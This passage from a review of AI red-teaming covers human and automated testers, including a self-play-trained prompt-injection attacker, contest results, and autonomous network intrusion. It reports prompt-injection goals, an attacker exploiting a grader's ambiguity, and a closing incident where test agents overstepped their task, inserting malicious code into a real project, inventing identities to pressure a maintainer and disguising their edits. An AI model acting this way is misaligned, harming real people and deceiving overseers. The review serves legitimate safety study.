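This expertise is useful only if the organisation lets people apply it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One participant, an expert in risk and crisis management, was invited to test a government chatbot. He was given a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A junior tester could have done much of this. His manager also told him not to bother with attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed them, an assumption that a red team should check.

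Several organisations tested too late to act on what they found. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, when fixing a serious problem meant expensive rework. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win. Another team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and found that it could pause the sensors, a weakness the defenders could not fix. Leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

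Staff can also be too close to the people whose work they test. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Some red teams also lacked seniority. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior defending engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

Companies that hire experts still need to hear from users. A company building a therapy chatbot brought in psychologists, who contributed standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or annoying when they came from a chatbot, so the company shortened them. The psychologists knew therapy well but knew less about how people behave with an AI system.

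Ren and colleagues relied on interviewees' own accounts, and companies elsewhere may behave differently. Academic research also wastes expertise, by seldom seeking it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, all with a computer science background. None had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computing, although some had worked with them on other projects. Nineteen tested only single messages, so they could not find failures that develop over a conversation. Eight used people to check results, but most interviewees had no particular criteria for choosing them.

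This affected what they counted as harmful. A researcher working abroad struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Another, who was compiling stigmas to test, kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Such choices can carry over into later work, since ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets, usually along with their definitions of harm. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the sample provides little evidence about red teams inside large companies.

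The table compares the five kinds of tester. Its cost figures come from different years and countries and cover different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Testers | Tend to find | Cost | Tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Faults that take early access or knowledge of the system | Salaries, for a small number of people | Weak points their colleagues haven't thought of; harms to people unlike themselves |
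| Contracted experts | Answers that sound right to a layperson but aren't, and dangerous ones that would work | Fees, and time that is hard to get | How ordinary users behave |
| Crowdworkers | Common harms, in volume | Under $2 per conversation for Anthropic in 2022 | Specialised harms, and anything that slows down a worker paid by the task |
| Affected groups | Indirect insults, "positive" stereotypes, true-to-life situations | $38 per participant for a session of two hours or more in South Korea, plus the distress | Harms to other groups |
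| Open competitions | Attacks that work on many models | $171,800 in prizes for 62,000 successes | Harms the organisers didn't list, and failures with no clear test |

Different kinds of testers miss different problems, which is the main argument for using a mixture. The bakery might use its two security staff for attacks on the discount code, shop assistants for everyday conversations, customers with allergies for realistic questions, and a dietitian for a day or so. A public contest would make little sense for the bakery, since somebody would have to build the simulation and judge thousands of entries.

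### Training testers

Kim and colleagues gave their participants 20 minutes of training on what bias in AI looks like, why people red-team, how to record a conversation and how to rate a reply. Participants also got optional templates for six general strategies, with examples from unrelated subjects to avoid steering them. Most struggled at first, with stalled conversations and failed prompts, but improved markedly after eliciting their first harmful reply. Fourteen of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short. A campaign that gives each tester half an hour may therefore collect mostly beginners' attempts.

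Participants said the templates helped, but they would have preferred examples about their own stereotype, or prompts that had worked for other people. An organiser could let people work alone first and share successful attacks later, so that testers don't just copy them.

In *Statement of Interest*, a short paper for the HEARTS workshop, Han and E propose treating red-teaming as a way of learning, with feedback, time for reflection and tasks that become harder. They offer no data, and none of the studies reviewed here compared trained testers with untrained ones. Gray Swan's 2025 contest had some of these features. Entrants saw immediately whether an attack had worked, and the organisers introduced new behaviours each week for four weeks, but they did not measure how much entrants learned.

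Since testers differ so much, training can also help select them. The bakery could plant ten known faults in an old version of its chatbot and see how many each assistant finds in an hour. The instructions should describe only eight of the faults. An assistant who finds those eight but neither of the others is good at following instructions, but might not notice the bad advice about walnuts. Afterwards, everyone could rate 20 conversations that the dietitian has also rated, and discuss the ones where they disagreed with her.

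### Using experts where they are needed

Judging can take as much time as attacking. Weidinger and colleagues' participants spent 1,614 paid hours on attacks and 1,622 on judging them. Together, the two tasks took about 23 minutes per conversation. Testers received their rules at random, so someone with no medical training might be told to seek harmful medical advice. The study kept specialists for judging, where their expertise was needed. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs.

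Experts are also useful before testing starts. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees wanted specialists from many fields to write the first test cases and principles for automated tools, because the tools have no examples to work from in a field where nobody has collected any. Experts can help human testers in the same way. For example, a dietitian who mentions lactose-free cheesecake in the first hour gives all twelve shop assistants on a team an idea to test.

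Suppose the bakery can afford ten hours of her time, and she needs six minutes to read a conversation. Reading all 120 would take twelve hours and leave her no time to help with the preparation. Instead, she spends two hours on the definition of a failure and the first scenarios, and one hour training the assistants. That leaves seven hours, enough to read 70 conversations.

The assistants mark 30 conversations as failures or as doubtful. She reads these and another 40 picked at random from the other 90, because the assistants will have marked as safe the mistakes that only she can see. If three of those 90 contain an error like the cheesecake, the chance that her sample includes at least one is 1 − (50 × 49 × 48)/(90 × 89 × 88), or about 83 per cent. The chance that it includes all three is only about 8 per cent, but once she has found one, she can explain it to the assistants, who can then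 reread the remaining 50.

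## How automated attackers compare with people

The bakery's twelve assistants can hold 120 conversations in a day, while an automated attacker could hold thousands overnight. It is less clear whether the attacker would find as many faults, or the same kinds, because the best-known comparisons tested people and machines under rather different conditions.

### How an automated attacker works

An automated attacker is a language model with a goal and a way of sending messages to the target. At the bakery, the goal might be to make the chatbot call a product safe when the allergen sheet shows it isn't. The attacker writes a message, reads the reply, and uses it to write a better message, repeating this until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. In a cruder method, the model writes hundreds of unrelated messages without revising them, and the organiser keeps the ones that work.

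The most prominent automated attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI built mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI announced it in July 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026), and the company's researchers give the technical details in a paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red saves a draft attack in a file and tries it on the target. It then receives a record of what the target did, often with the probabilities of the target's words, and feedback from other models that act as judges.

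Wallace and colleagues measured how much revision helps an attacker, using a model that had not been specially trained to attack. They gave it the same number of queries either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each reply. The model succeeded more often with the sequence, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

OpenAI then trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents, the defenders, improve against each other. Each round has six steps:

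1. The training program picks a defender, an everyday task such as searching the web or reading email, a place where an outsider could plant text, and a harmful goal.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
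5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
6. Training adjusts both models towards the behaviour that earned rewards.

The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a method, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender.

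An attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow set of methods, while one trained against nine found attacks that worked on particular models but often failed on the others. Training against several defenders addresses a weakness OpenAI described in 2024, when it wrote that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

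### GPT-Red and the contest entrants

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, one of its older models, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13 per cent. The scenarios came from a public indirect prompt injection contest that OpenAI reproduced on its own systems.

Gray Swan ran that contest in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was open to people with any amount of experience and that 464 took part over three weeks. The prize fund was $40,000, or about $86 per entrant. Each attack had to make an agent do something harmful, such as marking an important email as read, and usually also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. Entrants used a web page that let them see the agent's response and try again before submitting an attack for judging.

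The 50 most active entrants made about 88 per cent of the attempts, an average of nearly 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. Skill was just as uneven. One entrant wrote a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. An average across everyone's attacks is a poor measure of what that person could do.

It is also unclear what the 13 per cent measures. It cannot be the share of contest scenarios in which somebody succeeded, because entrants broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent). They broke every other model, including GPT-5.1, in a larger share of the scenarios open to them. OpenAI's announcement refers to scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate, which suggests that OpenAI averaged over individual human attacks.

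If OpenAI took those attacks from the contest's published benchmark, few of them were aimed at GPT-5.1. Only 109 of the benchmark's 2,679 successful attacks came from attempts on GPT-5.1, partly because it joined for just the second of the two main waves. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on weak models often fail on stronger ones. GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.1 and fit each attack to it. The gap between GPT-Red and a skilled person given the same target and time could be much smaller than 71 points, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

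GPT-Red's lead came partly from testing its attacks on the target and partly from its training. Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model from which they had built GPT-Red. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, the result was about as good as the human attacks. GPT-5.5 improved considerably once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten separate data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stopped improving while GPT-Red continued to make progress. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, but other companies can get part of the benefit by letting a general-purpose model test its attacks on the target.

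In another comparison, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), people faced a harder test than automated attackers. The human contestants competed for a first prize of $8,000, and their attacks counted only if the agent also finished its user's task. Automated attacks only had to achieve the harmful goal.

Outside the contest, OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red was given a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine. This is good evidence that its attacks can work on a live system, although people chose the goals.

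OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, which then resisted all but one of the human attacks in the contest's dataset. The grader had wrongly counted that one as a success. GPT-Red itself succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios. Old attacks therefore lose their value as a test, and a programme needs an attacker that can write new ones.

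People can do that too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest five times between January and August 2026, and AI companies were jointly sponsoring a larger one on agents in the software customers use. Months after GPT-Red, developers evidently still think people's attacks are worth paying for.

### Scripts or skill?

An earlier study with many more human participants seems to show a similar advantage for automation. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free practice site run by their company, Dreadnode. Users try to make chatbots do forbidden things, such as revealing a secret string of characters. The data covered 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts.

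The researchers counted each combination of a user and a challenge as one case. Users who automated any of their work on a challenge eventually solved it in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand. These rates compare people who used scripts with people who did not. A user who had a program send hundreds of variations on an idea still had to think of the idea. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 also included manual sessions.

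The people who wrote scripts may have been better at the task. Suppose that experts solve 80 per cent of the challenges they try and beginners solve 30 per cent, with or without scripts. If experts account for 80 per cent of the scripted cases, the success rate for scripts is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30, or 70 per cent. If they account for 35 per cent of the manual cases, the manual rate is 47.5 per cent. These are almost exactly the rates in the study, even though scripts have no effect in this example.

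Persistence creates the same difficulty. Someone who sent five messages and left counted as a manual failure, while someone who cared enough to write a program was unlikely to leave so soon. The researchers' initial classification rules reinforced this by labelling sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. In the final data, automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. About 41 per cent of all users never solved anything.

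Differences in difficulty probably lower the overall success rate of automated attacks. As Mulla and colleagues point out, few people bother to automate something they can solve by hand in five minutes, so scripts will be more common on hard challenges. Comparing users on the same challenge removes this problem, and on 25 of the 30 challenges those who automated had the higher success rate. But some of these comparisons are based on only one or two automated solutions, and none of them adjusts for skill.

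Manual solutions were also quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. But the challenges people solved by hand were the easy ones, so this doesn't show that people should work by hand. A better experiment would recruit people of known ability, assign each challenge at random to be done with or without scripts, and give everyone the same time. The Crucible data support the narrower conclusion that people who automated their attacks solved more challenges, probably partly because of the automation and partly because of their own ability.

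### An attack without a planted route

A test from December 2026 involved much longer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. The models attacked ordinary computer systems rather than another AI model, but the work is similar to what security red-teamers do.

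Unlike many practice networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for attackers to find. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its builders had considered the likely threats and put the design through a security review. Both Astra models still got through in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had presented as its latest model as recently as July, failed every time. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

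The test conditions made the models' task somewhat easier. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The absence of defenders may matter a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with average success rates of 52 and 51 per cent respectively. Astra had improved on other tasks, but its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

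The institute compared three models with one another, not with people. Nobody had planted a route, but that does not mean experts had searched for one and failed. The test does show that a model can find its own way to a goal through a long series of steps, in a system whose designers had no answer in mind. That weakens the objection that automated attackers can only repeat what somebody has already shown them. The test also suggests that comparisons with people go out of date quickly, since the change from no successes to complete success took about five months.

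### Are people the bottleneck?

OpenAI says that reliance on people now limits how fast red-teaming can grow. Human exercises take a long time to design and run, so developers learn about new faults slowly. The exercises also produce too few attacks, of too few kinds, to train a model on. Wallace and colleagues add that a model trained on a small set of attacks learns to resist those particular attacks but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise says that manual work in general needs skilled staff and a lot of planning.

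GPT-5.6 gives this position some support. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that a user types into the chat. The model had trained on attacks from the same source, so the human attacks from the contest are a better check, and they failed too. People could not have written attacks for training as fast as GPT-Red did.

Those who think people are still needed can answer that in all these tests the goals were fixed and success was easy to check. The table shows what each test counted and gives an example of a failure it would have missed.

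| Test | What counted as success | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection contest | In 39 of 41 scenarios, a program had to detect a specified harmful action; in most of them, a model also judged the agent's answer | An agent that does nothing forbidden but insults the user |
| Vending machine | A changed price, a new order or a cancelled one | Bad advice to a customer with an allergy |
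| Crucible | The user completed the challenge, often by extracting a secret | A harmful reply that doesn't contain the secret |
| Zero Energy | The model compromised the network | An attack that defenders would have noticed |

No one in these tests had to decide whether a joke about a regional university was harmful. In Kim and colleagues' study of prejudice about regional universities, participants judged some of their own attempts to be ambiguous, whereas a program that checks whether an order was cancelled would never return that result.

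Automatic checks can also mislead an attacker. Wallace and colleagues describe a target that was told not to use pictograms. An attacking model learned to win by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the program that checked the replies counted Chinese characters as a violation. They report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this one. A person would see at once that nothing had gone wrong, but the program keeps rewarding the attacker.

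Severity is a partial exception. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red to get forbidden content out of a model, it scored each reply by how close it came to the most harmful answer possible under the relevant policy. This lets the attacker distinguish a slight lapse from a serious one, but somebody has to write the policy and decide what the worst answer would be. GPT-Red has also had less training on forbidden content, long conversations and images than on text-based prompt injection. Its results are therefore least informative about the campaigns that expose red-teamers to the most disturbing material.

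In *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda, who develops such agents, says that the model directing an attack sometimes refuses to plan it because it interprets the red-teamer's purpose as harmful, especially on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. He also believes that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, manipulation that depends on context, and attacking new kinds of system. This is a practitioner's impression, as nobody had formally compared his agent with expert humans.

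*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to replacing people for a more general reason. Red-teaming has no standard definition of success, so people have to judge what counts as success. If an organisation automates before deciding what it is looking for, it will get many results from tests whose purpose nobody has examined.

Automated attackers and people are hardest to compare on failures that nobody listed in advance. Wallace and colleagues write in a footnote that their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. Yet an early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that was new to OpenAI and that other researchers found independently. The attack was a new way to reach a goal that someone had already set. Noticing a new kind of harm is a different task,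 although models may be able to help with that too. In 2024, OpenAI used GPT-4T to suggest goals for attackers within a subject that its researchers named.

The two positions overlap less than they seem to. There is fairly strong evidence that automated attackers can outdo most people at reaching a stated goal, though the size of the lead is uncertain. An organisation whose goals can be checked by a program therefore has little reason to have scarce experts write thousands of attacks by hand. Neither side has comparable evidence about cultural harm, so an organisation can't use the 84 per cent figure to justify dismissing the people who define harms and judge replies. The missing evidence doesn't show that people are better at finding cultural harm either, and Weidinger and colleagues found no significant advantage even for testers who belonged to the group under attack.

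Researchers could test this directly by extending the Korean study. Twenty graduates of regional universities and an automated attacker would each try to get the same chatbot to express prejudice, with the same number of messages and no list of stereotypes. Other graduates of those universities would judge the replies without knowing whether a person or the automated attacker wrote each attack, and count the different kinds of prejudice each side uncovered. If the automated attacker found everything the graduates did, it would be hard to justify asking people to do work that distressed participants in the original study.

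## Combining people and automated attackers in one campaign

People and automated attackers can also work on the same campaign. At the bakery, the dietitian and three customers with allergies might spend a morning with the chatbot and write 20 seeds, each describing an attack. In one, a customer with a milk allergy asks about the lactose-free cheesecake. A language model then writes 50 variants of each seed, changing the product, the phrasing or the kind of customer, and an automated attacker runs the 1,000 conversations overnight. An automated grader marks the replies. The dietitian reads the suspected failures, a random sample of the rest and anything odd, and uses what she learns to write new seeds.

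### What people decide at each step

| Step | What a person decides | What goes wrong if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Explore and write seeds | Which harms matter, and which situations are true to life | The model produces thousands of versions of a few familiar ideas |
| Vary and extend | What may change and what has to stay the same | Variants turn into questions with a different right answer |
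| Run the attacks | What the attacker can reach, and when to stop it | The attacker affects people outside the test |
| Grade | What counts as a failure, and which doubtful cases go to a person | The grader repeats one mistake across the whole campaign |
| Review | Which replies to read, and whether an odd one reveals a new problem | Failures that the grader can't recognise stay hidden |
| Write new seeds | Which discoveries to pursue and which old seeds to drop | The next round repeats the last one |

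Variation can introduce errors that go unnoticed. Suppose the model changes the customer's milk allergy to lactose intolerance. Lactose-free cheesecake is fine for that customer, so a grader that still expects a warning will record a failure when the chatbot answers correctly. The dietitian could probably catch most such errors by reading three variants of each seed before the run.

Another variant might by chance describe a customer whose lips are tingling after eating a slice of walnut cake. The chatbot correctly says that the cake contains walnuts and suggests a plain sponge next time. The grader passes this reply because the chatbot has not called an unsafe product safe, but the dietitian sees that the customer may need urgent medical help. She writes a new seed about customers who already have symptoms, and the model varies the symptoms and products in the next round.

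She will see such a reply only if it is in a conversation she reads. If the grader flags 60 conversations, she has time in her ten hours to read those and 40 of the other 940. If one in 20 of the unflagged conversations contains a failure, her sample has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one in 100 does, the chance falls to about a third. So she also needs a way to pick out unusual replies, such as those on which two graders disagree.

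### Expanding human prompts with Seed2Harvest

Seed2Harvest, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, automates the middle of this workflow for image generators. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) describe an early version in *From Seed to Harvest*. Their seeds were harmless-looking prompts from a public challenge to make image generators produce unsafe pictures.

1. The researchers chose 1,000 of the challenge's 3,748 distinct prompts, with 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence, and drew on as many contributors as possible.
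2. Contributors had noted how their attacks worked. The researchers analysed these notes and identified seven strategies, such as vague wording or a change of country.
3. For every combination of seed and strategy, four language models each wrote five variants.
4. A program sorted the 20 variants into four groups by similarity and kept one from each.
5. Five image generators made a picture from each prompt, and three automatic classifiers judged the pictures.

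The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, whereas the original challenge had taken months. It should have produced 28,000 prompts, but the language models refused to vary some particularly sensitive seeds, which left 27,650. Someone should check which subjects have gaps as a result. Attacking models can also refuse, and Dheekonda's team chose Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as its attacker partly to avoid this, according to *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*.

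The volume is impressive, but the success rates are mixed. The percentages show how many pictures each classifier flagged.

| Source of prompts | Nudity classifier | Sexual-content filter | General classifier | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| Models given only a seed | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
| Models given only a strategy | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
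| Seed2Harvest | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

Seed2Harvest did better than the human prompts on one classifier and worse on two. Quaye and colleagues call its performance comparable, and more consistent than that of the two partial methods. The one improvement was on a filter that compares pictures with a list of sexual concepts. This filter flagged 40.7 per cent of the pictures from bias seeds, slightly more than the 39.6 per cent from sexual seeds, so Seed2Harvest's higher rate on it doesn't show that the method found more bias. The general classifier, which is meant to cover bias, hate and violence, flagged only 6.4 per cent of the pictures from bias seeds.

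The comparison also favours people because their figures come from pictures that contributors had submitted to the challenge as examples of failure, while Seed2Harvest's include every picture the generators made. Yet no classifier flagged more than 41 per cent of the submitted pictures, so each evidently misses a lot that people object to. In one of the paper's examples, a model given a prompt about Friday prayers showed only Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services. Each picture may look unobjectionable on its own, so a person has to notice the pattern.

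Diversity improved more clearly. Besides counting places, Quaye and colleagues measured how evenly the prompts were spread among them, using Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all mentions that go to place *i*. An entropy of *H* is equivalent to 2^*H* places mentioned equally often. The human prompts had an entropy of 5.28, equivalent to about 39 places, and the expanded set had 7.48, equivalent to about 179. With 28 times as many prompts, the expanded set had between four and five times the effective range of places. A later version, in *Bridging the Scale Gap*, increased geographic and demographic coverage about twentyfold on average across three datasets, and its prompts were again about as successful as human ones.

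A language model can name a country in a prompt without knowing what would offend or mislead people there. Quaye and colleagues warn that the models learned mostly from English text and may fill the gaps with stereotypes, and that a narrow set of seeds can lead to more of the same bias. They also used image generators that were already old in 2025, such as DALL-E 2. Their results support using Seed2Harvest to try human ideas in many more settings with little effort, but give less reason to think that its prompts succeed more often or that a programme can stop reviewing the images.

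### Writing personas

A seed can also specify who is asking. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite prompts from the point of view of a persona, a short description of an imagined person. Some personas were expert attackers, such as a political strategist, and others were everyday users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers added personas to an existing automated method that varies prompts by type of harm and style of attack, and tested the combined method on six models from three families.

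Without personas, the method succeeded in 15.3 per cent of attempts on average. With one fixed expert persona, a "historical revisionist", it succeeded in 25.7 per cent, but the prompts became slightly more alike. When a model generated expert personas to suit each prompt, the success rate was 22.3 per cent and the prompts' diversity score rose from 0.592 to 0.632. Generated personas of everyday users raised the score to 0.670, but the success rate was only 16.0 per cent. The diversity score measures how few words the prompts share, so two differently worded prompts about the same harm count as diverse. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts and judged the replies, and was also one of the six targets. All six are now well behind the leading models.

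Deng and colleagues acknowledge that generated personas can be stereotypical and don't replace human experience. They therefore built an interface in which people write personas, see what the model generates from them, and edit the prompts. Eleven industry practitioners tried it. Each spent about ten minutes attacking by hand, ten using a menu of harms and attack styles, and thirty using personas.

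All the participants got prompts they would not have thought of, even though they had written the personas themselves. Some used the model's suggestions to get unstuck, without following them closely. Four revised a persona after seeing the prompts it produced, much as the dietitian would revise her seeds. One participant said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. This is a reason for the bakery to have customers with allergies read a few prompts written as if by people like them.

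Participants who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (*r* = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (*r* = −0.68). This suggests that time is better spent refining attacks than writing more personas. But with 11 participants, the plausible range for the first correlation is 0.35 to 0.94, and Deng and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses to test. They also report no successes for one participant but elsewhere describe that person as having jailbroken the model. All participants used the three methods in the same order, so practice may partly explain how well the persona sessions went.

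The study did not measure distress, but some of its findings are relevant to well-being. Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves. They were more reluctant to increase the harm in prompts from these personas than in prompts from a third-person character. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Another said the interface made the work feel more like brainstorming together than attacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that future tools could let testers switch between the two points of view to control how close they get to the material.

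However, invented characters may produce attacks that are further from real users' experience. The distance they create also made participants more willing to push towards sensitive material, so they might end up reading worse replies. A study with one short session can't show whether testers who feel less involved at the time are better off after a month of such work.

Personas that name a race or religion also create a risk that a programme will start treating a group as a useful way to break the model. Deng and colleagues recommend describing what a person does and their circumstances, involving people from the community where the stakes are high, and reporting which personas failed to elicit harm as well as which succeeded. A nurse buying cakes for a night shift, with one colleague allergic to sesame, gives the bakery's model more useful detail than an age and a nationality.

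### Learning from real users

A simulated user can be coherent and still behave unlike any real user. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, faced this problem when it evaluated how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It created 157 simulated users, had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants, and published the results in August 2026.

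To make these simulated users more realistic, the researchers needed to know how people talk to chatbots about their mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used the patterns to improve its simulated users and to check the results. It has also published a dataset that describes how people use ChatGPT and Claude to talk about their mental health, so other testers don't have to guess. The patterns come from only two companies, so they may fit other chatbots' users less well.

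More than 30 experts with clinical knowledge also helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half were less clear-cut, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation. One of these was helping with a story about suicide when details suggest that the story may be about the user's own suicide. This is the same kind of discovery as the customer with tingling lips. Once the team had defined the behaviour, the judges could check every conversation for it, which would have taken a clinician about 5,000 hours at six minutes per conversation.

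Simulation also let Transluce test many models with the same user, which is impossible with real people, and meant that nobody in crisis had to take part. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often real users get such replies, because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases.

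A small programme can do something similar with its own records. The bakery's chat logs, with names removed, might show that customers rarely state an allergy in a full sentence, and instead type "any nuts in this??" or mention a daughter's allergy five messages after asking about birthday cakes. A model that writes variants from these logs will produce more plausible customers than one given only the word "customer".

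### Keeping testers' skill and control

A mixed workflow can still reduce experts to clearing a queue. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* warns of this, citing social media platforms that automated part of content moderation to review more posts at lower cost. Moderators had to keep up, often without more support, and many left or sued. Automatic filters sometimes added to the load by flagging harmless posts, such as some about LGBTQ+ subjects, which people then had to clear.

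The paper proposes judging automation by whether it builds testers' skill, leaves them in charge of important decisions, and adapts to the setting. Moderators who specialise in terrorism, for example, learn to recognise things that a newcomer would miss. If automation leaves testers no time to develop this kind of expertise, the programme gradually loses the knowledge that its seeds and definitions depend on. Tools can also help people learn, for example by giving new testers increasingly severe material, or by varying an expert's prompt so that she can see which changes matter. The paper also argues against treating workers mainly as victims, because in moderation this encouraged companies to automate the work when they could have improved its conditions.

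None of this comes from measurements of red-teamers, and the comparison with moderation has limits. Moderators don't control how many posts other people create, whereas a red-team manager can choose to run fewer attacks. *PersonaTeaming* offers slight support for the idea that people can learn from tools, since some participants applied strategies from the model's suggestions elsewhere, but the sessions lasted only about an hour.

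If the bakery's dietitian spends all her time confirming what the grader has flagged, she will never see the problems it can't detect. The bakery could reserve two hours in each round for her to explore freely. It should also let her change the definition of a failure, drop a useless line of attack, and tell the manager that 1,000 more conversations about cheesecake are unnecessary.

### Supervising attacks while they run

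The bakery's attacker works overnight, while the people who designed the campaign are asleep. This is harmless if the attacker can only exchange messages with a chatbot, but risky if it can browse the web and create accounts, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data, on simulated networks. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

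In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left public notes on GitHub, which later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

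These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the test had no monitoring of its own. If someone had read a random ten of the 122 runs afterwards, there would have been only an 8 per cent chance of including the one with the worst attack, and by then the agent would already have contacted the maintainer.

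Several human decisions contributed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went beyond the task in some runs where the instructions were correct.

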